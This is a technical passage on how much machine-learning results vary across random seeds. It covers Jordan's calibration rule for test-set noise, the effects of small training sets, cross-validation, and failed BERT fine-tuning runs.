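With two categories, calibration also determines the size of the spread. If 80% of runs classify each of 100 images as positive, calibration means that 80 of the images are positive and 20 are negative. A run gets each positive image wrong with probability 0.2 and each negative image wrong with probability 0.8, so it makes 16 errors on average in each group, for an error rate of 32%. The variance for each image is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in either category, which is exactly half the error rate.

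The same holds for any q, where the error is 2q(1 − q) and the variance per image is q(1 − q). Averaged over all images, the variance is therefore half the recipe's error. This gives Jordan's rule for two categories:

expected variance = error/(2n) + (1 − 1/n) · genuine variance

When the genuine variation is small, the spread is about √(error/(2n)). A developer can estimate this from a single run, as two examples show:

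- With 10% error on 1,000 test examples, the variance is 0.10/2,000, or 0.00005, and the spread is 0.71 points.
- With 25% error on 277 test examples, the variance is 0.25/554, or 0.00045, and the spread is 2.1 points.

The rule assumes that the test examples are independent random draws from one source, that the recipe is class-wise calibrated on that source, and that there are two classes. It gives the variance averaged over possible test sets, so the variance on a particular test set can differ somewhat.

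To test the rule, Jordan divided CIFAR-10's ten categories into a positive and a negative group in all 511 possible ways. The rule predicted the spread with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

### More than two categories

With k categories, runs can give several different wrong answers to the same image, and the variance no longer has to be half the error. Jordan proves a lower bound for calibrated recipes:

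expected variance ≥ error/(nk)

The variance is closest to this bound when the runs divide their answers evenly among all k categories. For the 64-epoch CIFAR-10 networks, the bound is 0.0558/100,000, which corresponds to a spread of 0.075 points, half the measured spread. For the ImageNet networks, with 1,000 categories, the bound corresponds to a spread of about 0.008 points, compared with a measured 0.118, so it is of little use when there are many categories.

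The same algebra gives an upper limit on measurement noise. If a share q_c of runs chooses category c, the expected error on such images is Σ q_c(1 − q_c) and the expected variance is Σ q_c²(1 − q_c). The variance is at most half the error, and it equals half when the runs choose between only two categories. For a calibrated recipe, measurement noise can therefore cause a variance of at most error/(2n). For CIFAR-10, the noise must lie between 0.075 and 0.167 points. The predicted 0.145 is near the top of that range, as expected if the runs mostly choose between two or three plausible categories.

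### How well the calibration assumption holds

Two networks trained the same way disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. Summers and Dinneen's networks fit this pattern, with an error of about 10% and a disagreement of 10.7%. While trying to explain it, Jiang and colleagues found by experiment that neural networks are class-wise calibrated, though no one has proved that they must be. Suppose there are two categories and a share q of runs choose the first for an image. Two runs then disagree on that image with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that a share q of such images do belong to the first category, so the average error on them is also 2q(1 − q).

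The match is looser when only the seed changes, which is the case Jordan studied. Jiang and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images:

| What differed between runs | Error (%) | Disagreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initialisation | 33.6 | 34.8 |
| Initialisation only | 33.7 | 30.7 |
| Sample order only | 33.5 | 30.2 |

When only the initialisation or the sample order changed between runs, disagreement was about a tenth below the error, and the measured miscalibration was about twice as large as when the data changed too.

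A gap of this size has little effect on the rule. With two categories, the variance per image is q(1 − q), which is half the disagreement whether or not the recipe is calibrated. Calibration is needed only to substitute the error for the disagreement. If the disagreement is a tenth lower than the error, the rule overestimates the spread from measurement noise by about 5%. A developer with two trained networks can avoid the assumption by estimating the variance as disagreement/(2n), which does not require labelled test examples.

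Calibration may fail more seriously on harder data. Kirsch and Gal repeated the experiments in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) and found that collections of networks become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even on data similar to the training set. They also note that checking calibration on new data requires labels. The 511 tasks all used the same photographs, so the close fit there may not hold elsewhere.

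### Two formulas for two questions

Many researchers estimate the uncertainty of a test score with the binomial formula, which gives a variance of error × (1 − error)/n. For the 64-epoch networks, this is 0.0558 × 0.9442/10,000, or a standard deviation of 0.23 points, well above the measured 0.149. Jordan found that on the 511 two-category tasks, the calibration rule's average squared difference from the measured variance was about 1/70 of the binomial formula's.

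The binomial formula still correctly estimates how far one network's score may lie from its true accuracy, as it did for Bouthillier and colleagues' resampled test sets. The formula for independent errors instead estimates how much the scores of different runs vary on the same test images.

The two are connected, because the binomial variance has two parts:

error × (1 − error) = average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) + variance of eᵢ across images

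For the CIFAR-10 networks, this is approximately 0.0527 = 0.0210 + 0.0317. Dividing each term on the right by 10,000 and taking its square root gives 0.145 points for the part that differs between runs and 0.18 points for the part that all runs share. The shared part comes from how easy or hard the sampled images are, so it does not appear in the spread between runs, and doing more runs does not remove it.

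The average over 60,000 runs gives the recipe's mean score on these 10,000 images almost exactly, but its average true accuracy, θ, is still uncertain by about 0.18 points. The binomial figure of 0.23 points is the one to use when estimating how well a single network will do on new images. Comparisons between reruns on the same test set should instead use 0.149 points, the standard deviation of scores across runs. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 0.21 points, so a lead of 0.2 points is ordinary.

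In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for tests of language models. Benchmark accuracy is their term for performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is their term for performance on the wider population of similar questions.

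*VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) tests models that interpret images and video. Its developers ran one trained model three times with different seeds, and the standard deviation of its scores was below 0.5 points on each of the five tasks they measured. They warn against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because every run used the same questions, and the choice of questions is the larger source of uncertainty. The figures also exclude variation from training, because the seeds affected only the testing.

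Some tests need a further term. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error, on small maps. Its model of the scores has four sources of variance:

- real differences between training seeds, which correspond to genuine variation;
- maps that are harder for every agent, which correspond to the shared 0.18 points;
- maps on which one seed's agent does unusually well or badly, which correspond to the 0.145 points;
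- chance differences when the same agent tries the same map again.

Image classifiers normally lack the last source, because a trained network gives the same answer each time it receives the same image.

### Where genuine variation is large

Jordan (2023) called the variance between runs "harmless and inevitable" in the subtitle of the study's first version, *Calibrated Chaos*, but dropped the phrase in later versions. All versions report cases in which runs of one recipe differ substantially in true accuracy.

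If errors were independent, the spread in test accuracy after 4 epochs of training would be 0.22 points, but the measured spread was 0.56. The estimated genuine variation is 0.52 points, about sixteen times the estimate for 64 epochs.

Too large a step size has a similar effect. Jordan trained 1,000 networks at each of several step sizes. A step size of 0.5 gave the highest accuracy and the lowest spread, 0.148 points. Doubling it raised the spread only to 0.168 points but increased the estimated genuine variance fivefold. Most of the spread at the best setting is measurement noise, so the genuine variance can grow several times over while the total spread changes little. Jordan conjectures that the best step size is generally the largest one that does not cause much genuine variation.

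The other exceptions are unstable fine-tuning and test data unlike the training data. For example, the estimated genuine variation was 2.08 points for fine-tuning the language model BERT-large and 0.257 points for a network trained on photographs and tested on sketches.

Newer fine-tuning studies also report spreads too large for the test set to explain. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a language model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed. Two runs scored 76.2 and 76.4 on 1,000 questions, and the third scored 68.7. The gap between the best and worst runs is 7.7 points, while they put the sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points. All three runs answered the same questions, so measurement noise should make them differ by less than that figure implies, which makes the gap even more unusual.

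*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22, or a spread of 4.3 points, across five seeds on RTE, a task of deciding whether one text implies another. RTE's public validation set has 277 examples, for which the rule predicts a spread of 2.1 points at 25% error. Five runs estimate the spread only roughly, but a value twice as large as predicted probably includes genuine differences between the models.

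### Measures other than accuracy

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half test on certified robustness. Certified robustness is the share of test images for which software can prove that no change to the pixels, up to a fixed size, would alter the network's answer. They trained ten small ResNets on MNIST and ten on images of the surface of Mars, some showing frost, and tried to certify 100 images for each network.

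On MNIST, the networks' accuracies had a spread of 0.057 points, but at one size of pixel change their certified robustness averaged 54.3% with a spread of 28.9 points. Measurement noise cannot explain a spread that large, because independent outcomes on 100 images give a spread of at most 5 points. When Le and Cao split the images in half, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.966.

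The Mars results are less clear. At five of the six sizes of pixel change, the spread was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, which is close to the limit for measurement noise, and the correlation between halves was as low as 0.311. Le and Cao doubt that Jordan's result extends to certified robustness and expect the variance to remain even with more test images. The MNIST results support them, but most of the Mars spread could be noise that more images would reduce. They do not dispute Jordan's finding about accuracy.

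Robot experiments have very small test sets because someone has to carry out each trial. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained several types of controller for a robot arm and compared the differences between seeds with what chance would produce. The differences were real for SmolVLA, whose four seeds succeeded in 3, 9, 3 and 6 of 10 trials after training on 50 demonstrations. These seeds differed mainly in whether the arm started moving at all. Two other controllers, ACT and π0.5, showed no clear differences beyond chance. But with ten trials and a success rate near one half, chance alone gives a standard deviation of 16 points, so the test could easily miss a real difference of ten points.

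*The FID Lottery* (2026) found that when image generators were trained with different seeds, the spread in their FID scores did not shrink as training converged. FID compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. It is not an average of right and wrong answers, so the formula for independent errors does not apply to it.

### Checking earlier results against the limit

The formulas can also show whether measurement noise could explain the spreads in earlier experiments. The binomial figure is an upper limit on the noise between runs, with or without calibration, because the average of eᵢ(1 − eᵢ) cannot exceed error × (1 − error). If a measured spread is clearly above that limit, the networks must differ in true accuracy. The table compares the measured spreads with this limit and with the tighter limit for calibrated recipes.

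| Recipe | Test images | Measured spread (points) | Limit if calibrated (points) | Binomial limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 10,000 | 0.149 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Jordan, ImageNet | 50,000 | 0.118 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, short training | 10,000 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Picard, CIFAR-10, longer training | 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Coakley and Gundersen, CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 1.41 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
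| Coakley and Gundersen, Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 1.78 | 0.97 | 1.23 |

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet spreads could be almost entirely measurement noise. The spread across Picard's short runs is slightly above the tighter limit. If those networks were calibrated, this suggests some real variation, which one would expect when training stops early.

Coakley and Gundersen's spreads on CIFAR-100 and Oxford Flowers are far above both limits. After subtracting the binomial variance, the remaining variation is at least 1.3 points on each data set, although a few failed runs could account for part of it. Both data sets have far fewer training images per category than CIFAR-10.

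## Why small training sets widen the spread

Coakley and Gundersen measured a spread of 1.78 points on Oxford Flowers, which has about 80 photographs of each kind of flower. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images in each category. Having little data widens the spread in two ways. Runs can differ more in what they learn from a small training set, so their true accuracy varies more. Small data sets also usually come with small test sets, which increase measurement noise.

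Small data sets are common. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) found in *Crossing the Validation Crisis* that more than half of the data sets in the most used fifth of OpenML, a public repository, have fewer than 1,000 examples.

### Fewer examples leave more solutions open

When the training set is small, a model's random starting weights can affect its final predictions. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, x = (1, 1), with a correct output of 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly. Each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run that starts at (1, 0) ends at (1.5, 0.5). For the new input (1, 0), these runs predict 1 and 1.5. If the training set also contained x = (1, −1) with a correct output of 0, only the weights (1, 1) would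 fit, and every run would end there.

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, give the general result for linear models. With N weights and m training examples, where m is smaller than N, the examples determine at most m combinations of the weights. Gradient descent leaves the other N − m combinations at their random starting values. If the starting weights have a variance of 1/N, they add this much variance to the prediction for a new input x:

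variance from initialisation = ‖x⊥‖²/N

Here x⊥ is the part of x that points in directions missing from the training examples, and ‖x⊥‖ is its length. Suppose a model has 1,000 weights and its inputs point in random directions. With 100 training examples, x⊥ makes up about 90% of the squared length of x, and with 900 about 10%. The extra examples therefore cut this part of the variance to about a ninth. The formula is not exact for networks with hidden layers, but they too usually have far more weights than a small training set can determine.

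The choice of examples also matters more when there are few of them. Two random sets of ten tulip photographs may differ a lot in their share of yellow tulips, while two sets of a thousand will be much more alike. *Is More Data Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports this effect for text used to train a small language model. Moderate and large random samples had nearly the same word frequencies, and the variation across seeds fell quickly as the samples grew.

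### Small data sets have small test sets

A developer who sets aside 20% of the data for testing gets 2,000 test examples from a collection of 10,000 and 40 from a collection of 200. For a two-category task with 10% error, the calibration rule described earlier predicts that noise causes a spread of 0.5 points on 2,000 test examples and 3.5 points on 40. Accuracy is also usually lower with less training data, which increases the noise further.

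Test-set noise does not always explain the whole spread between runs. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* describes a network that looks for the parasite that causes Chagas disease. Five training runs from scratch, each with a different seed, gave accuracies of 82.6%, 83.3%, 84.5%, 89.5% and 89.5%. The percentages reported for each run are consistent with a test set of 420 examples, 279 with the parasite and 141 without. For that many examples, the binomial limit on the standard deviation from test-set noise is 1.7 points, but the measured standard deviation is 3.4. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 3 points from differences between the trained models, though five runs give only a rough estimate.

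*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) gives similar evidence from a pretrained model adapted to find objects in images using only a few labelled examples. Across three seeds, the standard deviation averaged 28% of the mean score, ranging from 12% to 43% across eight data sets. Most of this variation seems to come from differences between the models themselves, because noise from the test images should have produced the most variation on the smallest test sets. The data set with the smallest test set, 34 images, had the lowest relative spread, and the one with the largest, 500 images, had one of the highest. However, three seeds give a poor estimate of each spread.

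### Separating the seed from the data

Retraining on one fixed training set shows only the variation due to the seed. Someone else who collected the same amount of data would also have different examples. The law of total variance splits the variance of a score into a seed part and a data part:

variance of score = average over training sets of (variance between seeds) + variance over training sets of (mean score)

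Suppose three training sets of the same size each get two seeds, and every network takes the same test:

| Training set | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 74 | 72 | 4 |
| B | 78 | 80 | 79 | 1 |
| C | 66 | 70 | 68 | 4 |

The seed part is 3, the average of the last column. The three means average 73, and the data part is the average of their squared distances from 73, which are 1, 36 and 25, or 20.7. The total variance is therefore 23.7, which matches the variance calculated directly from all six scores. The total spread is 4.9 points, but the seed part alone gives a spread of only 1.7 points. A developer who had only training set A and tried many seeds could therefore greatly underestimate how much the result would change with new data.

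These variances use the number of scores as the divisor, which is right if the six scores are the only possible outcomes. If they are a sample from many possible training sets and seeds, the divisor should be one less. The variance from seeds is then 6. The variance between the three means is 31, but 3 of that comes from seeds because each mean averages two runs, so the variance from the data is 28.

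### What happened as the training set grew

Neal and colleagues applied the same law to neural networks. They measured the variance of a network's outputs, averaged over the test inputs, rather than the variance of its accuracy.

They trained networks with a single hidden layer and varied its width, the number of neurons in it. For each width, they trained 50 networks on 50 different training sets, each drawn at random from the original set with repeats allowed. They did this with all of MNIST and then with just 100 of its digits. They assumed that less data could only increase the variance, and tested whether making the network wider would increase it too. Traditional theory predicts that it should, because a larger model can fit the quirks of its training set more closely. The variance fell as the networks became wider, even with 100 digits.

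To separate the variance due to the seed from the variance due to the training data, they trained 100 networks of each width, using ten training sets with ten seeds each, on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. As width grew, the variance due to the seed fell, while the variance due to the data rose slowly and then levelled off. Wide networks had much lower total variance, and most of it came from the data. Making a network wider can therefore reduce the effect of the seed on its outputs without removing the effect of a small training set.

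Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, measured variance across a wider range of training-set sizes. They used six data sets in which a network predicts a number, such as how many bicycles people will rent in Seoul. For each size from 10 to 2,000 examples, they drew 50 training sets, trained a network on each, and tested every network on the same test set. Because the training set and the seed changed together, their figures give the total variance but not how much each contributed.

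The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a network's forecast, including its uncertainty, with the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. The table shows results for two ways of estimating uncertainty on Kin8nm, a data set about the movement of a robot arm. In one, the network predicts its own uncertainty as a second output. In the other, MC dropout, the network makes 50 predictions with different neurons switched off.

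| Training examples | Direct: mean | Direct: spread | MC dropout: mean | MC dropout: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.21 | below 0.005 |
| 2,000 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.19 | below 0.005 |

With MC dropout, the spread shrank steadily as the training set grew. The variance was roughly proportional to n^−1.3, where n is the number of training examples, so ten times as much data cut the variance about twentyfold and the spread about 4.5-fold. With direct prediction, the spread fell at first, rose to a peak at 500 examples, and then almost vanished. At the peak, only 14% of single runs scored within 10% of the mean. The peak stayed at 500 when Zhan and colleagues used only 20 or 30 of the repetitions,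 so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

They found similar peaks on two other data sets. On the Seoul bicycle data, the direct method's spread was largest at 100 examples. They reported the typical error of a single run at that size as 93.6% of the mean, but the mean of 0.95 and spread of 0.48 in their tables give about 51%.

The peaks probably come from the direct method's loss, which divides the squared error by the predicted variance σ². The gradient that corrects a prediction μ towards the true value y is therefore proportional to (y − μ)/σ². If the error is 2 and σ² is 1, the gradient has size 2. If the network raises σ² to 100, the gradient shrinks to 0.02, and the poor prediction barely improves. A few runs that get stuck this way can greatly increase the variance across runs. Zhan and colleagues changed the loss so that high predicted variance weakens the gradient less, and the variance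 across runs then fell steadily on all three data sets they tested. Training four times as long, or keeping the best of ten runs, did not remove the peak on Kin8nm.

They suspect that middle sizes are the worst because there are enough examples to make runs differ but too few to correct the bad ones. They did not test this explanation separately. On four tasks with two categories, where the loss has no such variance term, the variance fell steadily for every method as the training set grew. Spread tends to fall with more data, but for a particular recipe it can rise over some range of sizes.

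Comparisons between tasks show a weaker pattern. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports a correlation of −0.25 between a task's training-set size and the variance of a fine-tuned language model's accuracy. Two of the larger tasks had high variance. Tasks also differ in difficulty and test-set size, so adding data to any one task could still strongly reduce its variance.

### Removing data and removing augmentation

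Jordan found that removing data augmentation affected the variance between runs more than cutting the training set did. One experiment trained on a fixed subset of 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and another used all 50,000 without augmentation. Both changes lowered the mean accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance was 3.5 times as large without augmentation as with the smaller training set, so the standard deviation was almost twice as large.

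Every run in the experiment with less data used the same 10,000 images, so the experiment measured only the variance due to the random seed. A different set of 10,000 images would probably have led to different errors.

The shared training images may also explain why the spread was smaller. If the 10,000 images include no photograph of a certain kind of truck, most runs will get such trucks wrong. These errors lower the mean accuracy but add almost nothing to the variance between runs. Jordan's results for ensembles fit this explanation, though Jordan leaves the mechanism open. Averaging many networks mainly corrects the errors they do not share, and it raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.2% without augmentation, but only to 89.8% with less data.

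The larger variance does not prove that the networks trained without augmentation differed more in true accuracy. For calibrated recipes with ten categories, the upper limit given earlier for the variance due to measurement noise is five times the lower limit, so noise alone can make one recipe's variance up to five times that of another with the same error.

Augmentation also blurs what counts as a small training set, since taking it away is in a sense a loss of data too.

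### Ranking models on a smaller subset

Although small training sets widen the spread, Bornschein, Visin and Osindero (2020) found in *Small Data, Big Decisions* that such sets can make it easier to tell which of two architectures is better. They trained a range of architectures on subsets of four image collections, from a few images per category up to the full collection. They used 30 seeds for each of the smaller collections and 5 for ImageNet, and chose the step size separately for each architecture and each subset.

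They found no pair of architectures that clearly swapped ranks as the training set grew, but the gaps between architectures changed. The gaps are small with hardly any data because every network does little better than guessing. They are also small with a great deal of data because all the networks approach the best possible performance. In between, the better architecture can be far ahead.

What matters for a reliable choice is the size of the gap compared with its own variation. Bornschein and colleagues measured this with a signal-to-noise ratio:

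signal-to-noise ratio = |Δ| / (standard deviation of Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between two architectures' losses on held-out images, but the same idea applies to accuracy. Suppose that, on the full training set, one architecture leads by 0.3 points and the lead has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the ratio of lead to standard deviation is 1.5. On a tenth of the data, the lead might be 2 points with a standard deviation of 0.5. The spread is wider, but the ratio is 4, so a single pair of runs is more likely to pick the better architecture. On ImageNet, 128,000 training images, a tenth of the set, gave a good ratio, and ResNets needed between a seventh and a quarter as many training steps as on the full set.

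These experiments used deliberately small training subsets but kept the test sets large, with 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. The results therefore reflect the effect of little training data without the added noise of a small test set. Someone with only 200 labelled images cannot copy the method, because measurement noise on a test set of 40 images would hide the gap.

The finding also holds only for networks that are large enough, which Bornschein and colleagues defined as networks that did not noticeably improve when doubled in size. They present the finding as a hypothesis and know of no theory that explains why the ranking should stay the same. In newer experiments by Eve and colleagues with pathology images and restaurant and shop reviews, the ranking of models could depend on the size of the training set. The models for reviews were pretrained, whereas Bornschein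 and colleagues trained theirs from random weights, so the two results may not conflict directly.

### Repeated splits and cross-validation

A developer with one small data set can still observe more of the variance than the part caused by the seed. One method is to shuffle the examples, set some aside for testing, train on the rest with a new seed, and repeat many times. Another is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five equal parts and trains five times, testing on a different part each time. Both methods change the training examples, the test examples and the seed together.

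*Boundary-aware geometric Mamba network for breast tumor segmentation in 3D MRI* reports results for a tumour-outlining network trained and tested on five random splits of the data, each with 80% of the cases for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The average Dice score, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and an expert's, was 71.4% with a spread of 2.3 points on one collection of scans and 79.2% with a spread of 1.3 points on another. These spreads combine all sources of variation, so they do not show how much came from easier or harder test cases.

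Averaging over several splits also gives a more precise estimate of a recipe's performance. If σ² is the variance of the score from one split, and τ is the covariance between the scores from two splits, the mean of K splits has this variance:

variance of mean = σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K

The covariance arises because the splits reuse the same examples. More splits shrink the first term towards zero, but the second approaches τ, a floor set by the size of the data set. Nadeau and Bengio, whose formula Eve and colleagues use, suggested that τ is about σ² times the share of examples used for testing. If one split has a standard deviation of 4 points and uses 20% of the examples for testing, σ² is 16 and τ is 3.2. The mean of five splits then has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, the mean of 20 has 2.0, and no number of splits would bring it below 1.8.

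Eve and colleagues found that extra splits often help more than Nadeau and Bengio's approximation suggests. They drew small studies from large public data sets, so that they could check each estimate against many unused examples. They measured how much larger a single test set would have to be to give as precise a score as the average of several splits. The approximation puts the limit at five times, but with 20 splits the measured figure reached about 11 times on real data. The comparison covers only the error from testing, not the variation in true accuracy between training sets.

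Retraining with new seeds on one fixed split cannot do the same, because every run still faces the same test examples.

Repeated splits can also reveal failed runs. Eve and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, on 3,000 reviews. XLM-RoBERTa scored higher than BERT in most single comparisons, but it occasionally failed badly, and its mean accuracy was slightly lower. BERT ranked first in 24% of the studies when they used a single split and in 56% when they averaged 20 splits.

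Cross-validation also helps to choose settings. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, searched for the best settings using between 100 and 3,000 medical images, with five random subsets of each size and five seeds per subset. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a healthy one.

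With 100 chest X-rays, a fixed split leaves 20 for validation, of which only four or five show pneumonia. Five-fold cross-validation validates on all 100, including about 23 with pneumonia. It reduced the gap between the chosen settings' validation score and their score on 21,348 test images by an average of 0.116 with 100 X-rays, but by only 0.012 with 3,000. The final networks' test AUROC improved less, by 0.051 with 100 X-rays and by 0.007 on photographs of skin lesions, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Cross-validation also took about five times as much training.

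When data are few, these methods leave three problems unsolved. The first is that the uncertainty of the average is hard to estimate. In the example above, the scores from 20 splits would typically have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, the square root of σ² − τ. Dividing by √20, as for independent scores, gives 0.8 points for the average, but the true figure is 2.0. Correcting this requires τ, which describes how the scores would vary together across data sets that the developer does not have. Nadeau and Bengio proved that no estimate of this uncertainty built from sums and products of the individual test losses is right on average in every case.

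Each network also trains on only part of the data. With 100 examples and five folds, the scores measure how well the recipe works with 80 training examples, and the final network, trained on all 100, may do better.

Finally, reshuffling adds no new cases. All the splits of 100 X-rays contain the same 23 or so cases of pneumonia, so if none of them shows a rare form of the disease, no split can test for it. Eve and colleagues simulated studies with as few as 5 labelled examples. More splits still helped, but they improved precision less than in larger studies, because an example tested in one split was more likely to strongly influence training in another.

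## Language models: spread in pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in stages, each of which uses random numbers. In pretraining, the model learns to predict words in a very large collection of text. Post-training then adapts it to particular uses. This can include fine-tuning on examples with correct answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the attempts that score well. Fine-tuning has produced some of the widest spreads in results between runs, partly because it often uses only a few thousand examples.

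### BERT fine-tuned 2,100 times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times with the same settings to find out how much the results depend on the seed. Nearly all of the model's roughly 340 million parameters started from the same pretrained values in every run. Only a new final layer of 2,048 weights, which turns the model's output into one of two answers, started from random values. One seed set those values and another set the sample order.

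The four tasks were deciding whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether one text implies another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) and whether a comment from a film review is positive (SST). For each of the first three, Dodge and colleagues combined 25 initialisation seeds with 25 order seeds, for 625 runs per task. For SST they used 15 of each, for 225 runs.

| Task | Training examples | Validation examples | Score for always giving the commonest answer | Spread |
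|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 409 | 75 | 6.1 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 277 | 53 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 1,043 | 0 | 10.1 |
| SST | 67,000 | 873 | 51 | 0.28 |

The RTE and SST scores are accuracies. The MRPC score is the average of accuracy and F1, and the CoLA score is a correlation between the model's answers and the correct ones, multiplied here by 100.

The two sources of randomness again had almost the same effect. The spread averaged 5.8 points among MRPC runs that shared an initialisation and 5.9 among those that shared a sample order, both only slightly below the total of 6.1.

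Dodge and colleagues also tested whether some seeds are better than others on average. On every task, the initialisation with the best average score beat the one with the worst by a statistically significant margin, and the same was true of sample orders. This test is biased towards a positive result because they picked the best and worst seeds after seeing the scores. There are 300 possible pairs among 25 seeds and 105 among 15. If each p-value (the probability of a gap at least that large by chance) is multiplied by the number of pairs, only two of the eight comparisons, initialisation on MRPC and sample order on SST, stay below the usual 5% threshold.

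Better evidence comes from initialisation seed 12, which ranked first on RTE and CoLA, second on MRPC and third on SST. If rankings on different tasks were unrelated, some seed would reach the top three on all four in only about 1 in 200 such studies, although nobody set that criterion in advance. Some starting values may therefore suit a particular pretrained model better than others. Seed 12 would not necessarily do well elsewhere, because other software or another architecture would generate different weights from it.

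### Failed runs and scores with two humps

Much of the spread on the three smaller tasks comes from failed runs, which never learned the task and scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common answer. On MRPC and RTE, the scores form two peaks, one for failed runs and one for successful runs. With the worst seeds, runs failed more often than they succeeded.

A mean and a standard deviation describe such scores badly. Suppose that nine RTE runs in ten score 71% and the tenth fails at 53%. The mean is 69.2%, which no run scores. If a share f of runs fails, the failures alone give this spread:

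spread from failures = (gap between the humps) × √(f(1 − f))

The standard deviation here is 18 × √(0.1 × 0.9), or 5.4 points, even though nine in ten runs get the same score. On CoLA, a failed run scores about 0. If the successful runs average 62, close to earlier published scores, fewer than three failures in a hundred would produce the whole standard deviation of 10.1.

The small validation set accounts for only part of the spread on RTE. With 277 examples, binomial measurement noise is at most 3.0 points at any accuracy. Subtracting its variance from that of the measured 6.9-point spread leaves at least √(6.9² − 3.0²), or 6.2 points, of genuine variation. On SST, the measured spread of 0.28 points is about two and a half examples and could be entirely noise. A calibrated recipe with about 5% error on 873 examples can have up to 0.5 points of measurement noise.

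Failures often showed early. On CoLA, Dodge and colleagues could pick out the failed runs halfway through the first of three epochs.

### Why the runs failed

Model size matters too. Jordan estimated 2.08 points of genuine variation from 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-large, but only 0.21 points from 1,000 runs of the smaller BERT-base.

*On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) traced the failed runs to vanishing gradients. Early in training, the gradients for most of the network shrank almost to zero, so the weights stopped changing usefully and the model did no better than guessing. The paper also tested and rejected two common explanations for this instability, small training sets and catastrophic forgetting, in which fine-tuning erases what the model learned in pretraining.

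Small training sets made fine-tuning less stable mainly because they usually meant fewer training steps. When Mosbach and colleagues cut a training set to 1,000 examples but kept the number of steps the same, most of the extra instability went away.

Part of their cure was to restore a correction that the original BERT software had left out of its optimiser, Adam. Adam divides a running average of the gradient, m, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, v. Both averages start at zero. Each step moves m a tenth of the way towards the new gradient, but moves v only a thousandth of the way towards its square. If the gradient stays the same, the ratio m/√v after t steps is

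(1 − 0.9ᵗ) / √(1 − 0.999ᵗ)

when it should be 1. It is 3.2 at the first step, 6.5 at the tenth and still 3.2 at the hundredth. Without the correction, then, the optimiser takes steps several times too large just when the model is most easily disturbed. With batches of 16, three epochs of RTE last only about 470 steps, and at the end of them the ratio is still 1.6. A long training run would soon leave this phase behind, but a short fine-tuning run never does.

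Mosbach and colleagues also recommended raising the step size gradually at the start and training for up to 20 epochs instead of three. Together these changes prevented nearly all the failures. The successful runs still varied, since models that fitted their training examples equally well differed in accuracy on new ones.

### Failures in a later set of measurements

Some runs still failed after 2020. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* tests RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT-large, on 13 language tasks with five seeds each. Its formula for variance takes a square root, so the values it reports are standard deviations. For RTE, the standard deviation is 18.2 points. The version of RTE it uses has 500 validation examples, so measurement noise cannot exceed 2.2 points and does not explain the spread.

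The paper does not give individual scores, but failed runs would reproduce its averages and spreads almost exactly. Three runs at 83% and two at 50%, about the level of guessing, would have a mean of 69.8% and a spread of 18.1 points, against a reported 69.6% and 18.2. On MultiRC, a reading task, four runs at 84.5% and one at 57% would have a mean of 79.0% and a spread of 12.3, against a reported 79.0% and 12.2.

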